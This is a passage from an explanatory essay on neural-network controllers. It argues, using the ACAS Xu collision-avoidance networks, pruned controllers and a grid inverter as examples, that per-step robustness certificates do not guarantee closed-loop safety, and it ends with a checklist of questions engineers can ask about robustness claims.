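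On most plants, the states don't repeat this way, and the certificate covers only the chosen number of steps. If a flow error of 0.1 litre per second persists uncorrected, the water level in the one-square-metre tank rises 2 cm in 100 steps. If the rim is 10 cm above the set-point, the tank would pass a 100-step safety check and start to overflow after step 500.

TASC also needs a known starting state, a deterministic plant and a simulator that can compute the next state from any state and action. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik point out that many verification methods require more, either the plant's equations or a known structure. But the simulator still has to be accurate, because the certificate doesn't account for anything the simulator omits, such as a leak.

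### Verified networks that steer aircraft into collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

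Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a new algorithm that searches for an input that violates a property, or proves that none exists. For example, they proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and that one network advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another network violated a property about consistent advice, and they planned to correct it by retraining.

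Katz and colleagues also tested one network for per-step certificates at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. At one input, a perturbation of size 0.05 could change the advisory, but none of size 0.025 could. These proofs rely on rounded computer arithmetic, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't strictly guarantee correct results.

All these results concern a single evaluation of a network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop under favourable assumptions:

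- the sensors are perfect;
- the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately;
- both aircraft fly at constant speed, the system's own at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200;
- the intruder flies in a straight line.

A collision here means that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude, known in aviation as a near mid-air collision.

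Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 groups and calculated which states one second earlier could have led to each group. They ran the networks on those earlier states, rounded to a grid, to see whether the networks would have given the advisory needed to reach the group. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range.

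The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding the states might have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran repeated the encounters with the original networks and exact states, and the aircraft collided again. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, an angle in the network's input jumped from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds before the collision, and the advisory switched from weak left to strong right.

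The verified properties don't rule out such encounters. A network that turns the aircraft whenever an intruder is directly ahead can still turn it onto a bad course or reverse the turn later. A per-step action certificate wouldn't have prevented the collisions either, because it only guarantees that sensor error won't change an advisory. The sensors were perfect, so each advisory was already the one the network gives on a correct reading.

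Random simulation would probably have missed some of the dangerous cases. For aircraft flying at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million random encounters. In 150 million encounters, the controlled aircraft never collided while flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also used the search to prove that the system with rounded inputs avoids every collision in this model when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks without rounding, and it checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in under half a second, so they could pass through it between checks.

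Bak and Tran found these collisions in an early prototype. They analysed the networks but not the original table, so their result doesn't show whether replacing the table with networks caused the collisions.

### A bound for pruned controllers

Pruning removes weights from a trained network so that it fits on a smaller computer. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, bounds how much this changes the controller's action. If π̂ is the policy after pruning one layer, then

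|π(x) − π̂(x)| ≤ C(x) |δW|,

where |δW| is the size of the change to that layer's weights. The factor C(x) depends on the size of x and on the network's weights and biases before pruning. If pruning affects several layers, their bounds add up. The inequality resembles a per-step action certificate, except that the policy changes and the reading stays correct.

Shamrai's proof never uses the plant's equation, which appears only in the problem statement, and Shamrai notes that the inequality applies to any network of this type. The abstract nevertheless describes the result as a link between network compression and closed-loop performance guarantees, and Shamrai writes that such guarantees "translate directly into performance and safety margins for autonomous systems".

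The scalar plant shows that a small bound on the change in action does not guarantee closed-loop stability. With a = 1.1 and controller slope k = 0.11, deviations shrink by 1% per step. If pruning lowers the slope to 0.09, the action changes by at most 0.02 at any state within 1 of rest, but deviations now grow by 1% per step.

The composition theorem from the previous section can supply the missing step. The unpruned loop amplifies action errors by at most a factor of 100. If pruning lowers the slope by 0.005, the action error within the region |x| ≤ 1 is at most 0.005, so the state deviates from its original course by at most 0.5. Every run that starts within 0.5 of rest therefore stays in the region. If pruning lowers the slope by 0.02, the bound on the deviation grows to 2, so the proof correctly fails.

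Shamrai's inequality bounds the action error, which is one of that theorem's three premises. An engineer would still have to prove the other two, that the original loop is stable and that the disturbed state stays in the region where the bound holds. Shamrai's problem statement assumes that the state stays in a set X whatever the controller does. If X is bounded, this assumption already limits the trajectory. If X is unbounded, the version of the inequality meant to hold throughout X gives an infinite bound.

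The paper's limitations paragraph accurately restricts the result to the action at one moment and excludes "trajectory-level safety constraints", which Shamrai hopes to cover in future work. So the paper doesn't supply the missing step, and Shamrai doesn't claim that it does.

The abstract of *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* goes further, with the claim that pruning "never makes the policy less robust". The theorem behind it shows only that pruning can't raise a particular upper bound on lost reward, which combines Zhang, Chen and colleagues' constant with an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. The policy's true sensitivity can still rise. Take

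u = 2 relu(y) − relu(y),

with a separate weight for each ReLU. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because the two terms partly cancel. Removing the second term raises the constant to 2, while the paper's estimate falls from 3.16 to 2.83. In the paper's own experiments on a simulated two-legged walker, robustness first improved with pruning but collapsed once more than half the weights were gone.

### Is the mistake the reader's?

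The definitions and theorems in these papers largely support the objection that the papers define precisely what they certify, and that anyone who reads an action bound as a guarantee about the plant has misread them. *CROP* defines certificates for actions and for rewards separately. Katz and colleagues leave to future work whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions. None of the papers discussed in this section proves a trajectory guarantee from an action certificate alone.

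The text surrounding the formal results is less careful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduce their work with a picture of a car that may hit a wall because its measured position is wrong, but their theorem bounds lost reward. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up to *Reluplex*, calls the verified ACAS Xu properties "safety properties" of a network used as a controller. These properties are relevant to safety, but the networks can satisfy them and still cause a collision.

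The word "stability" causes similar confusion. In *CROP*, an action is stable if a sensor error doesn't change it. In control theory, stability describes how the whole loop behaves over time. In the earlier example with a = 1.2, the two-ReLU policy's action at x = 6 is stable in *CROP*'s sense even though the loop is unstable.

The theorems are clear enough that a reader who studies them should not expect a closed-loop guarantee. Someone who reads only the abstract of Shamrai's pruning paper could reasonably expect one, because the correction appears only in the conclusion. These few papers don't show how common such wording is.

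### Questions to ask about a claim

Before relying on a robustness claim, an engineer can ask:

- Which disturbances does it cover, and where do they enter the loop?
- For which states does it hold, and what keeps the plant in those states?
- How many steps does it cover?
- What does it assume about the plant?
- Which quantity does it bound?

Suppose a supplier advertises the grid inverter from the previous section as "certified robust to sensor errors of up to 0.1%". Its controller has a slope of 1.5, and the documentation includes a proof that such an error changes the controller's action by at most 0.15 units.

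The proof covers only errors in the voltage sensor. A nearby factory switching a large motor on and off changes the voltage directly. With X = 0.5, the loop's gain for such disturbances is 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4, so switching that would move the voltage by 0.5% without the controller can move it by up to 2% if it happens in time with the loop.

If the controller is a neural network, the certificate may hold only for voltages within, say, 5% of the intended value. The supplier would then have to show that the voltage stays in that range. The certificate can't show this, because it covers a single control step and assumes nothing about the grid. It remains valid when a line fails and X rises to 0.8, even though the loop is then unstable. The certificate also bounds the inverter's reactive power, whereas the equipment connected to the grid depends on the voltage.

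With a lower slope of 1, the supplier could make a much more useful claim. Assume that X never exceeds 0.8, that the sensor error is at most 0.1%, that other disturbances move the voltage by at most 0.5% per step, and that no other controller responds to the same voltage. If the voltage starts within 2.9% of its intended value, it then stays within 2.9% at every later step. The proof takes one line: if the deviation is at most 2.9%, the next one is at most

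0.8 × (2.9 + 0.1) + 0.5 = 2.9%.
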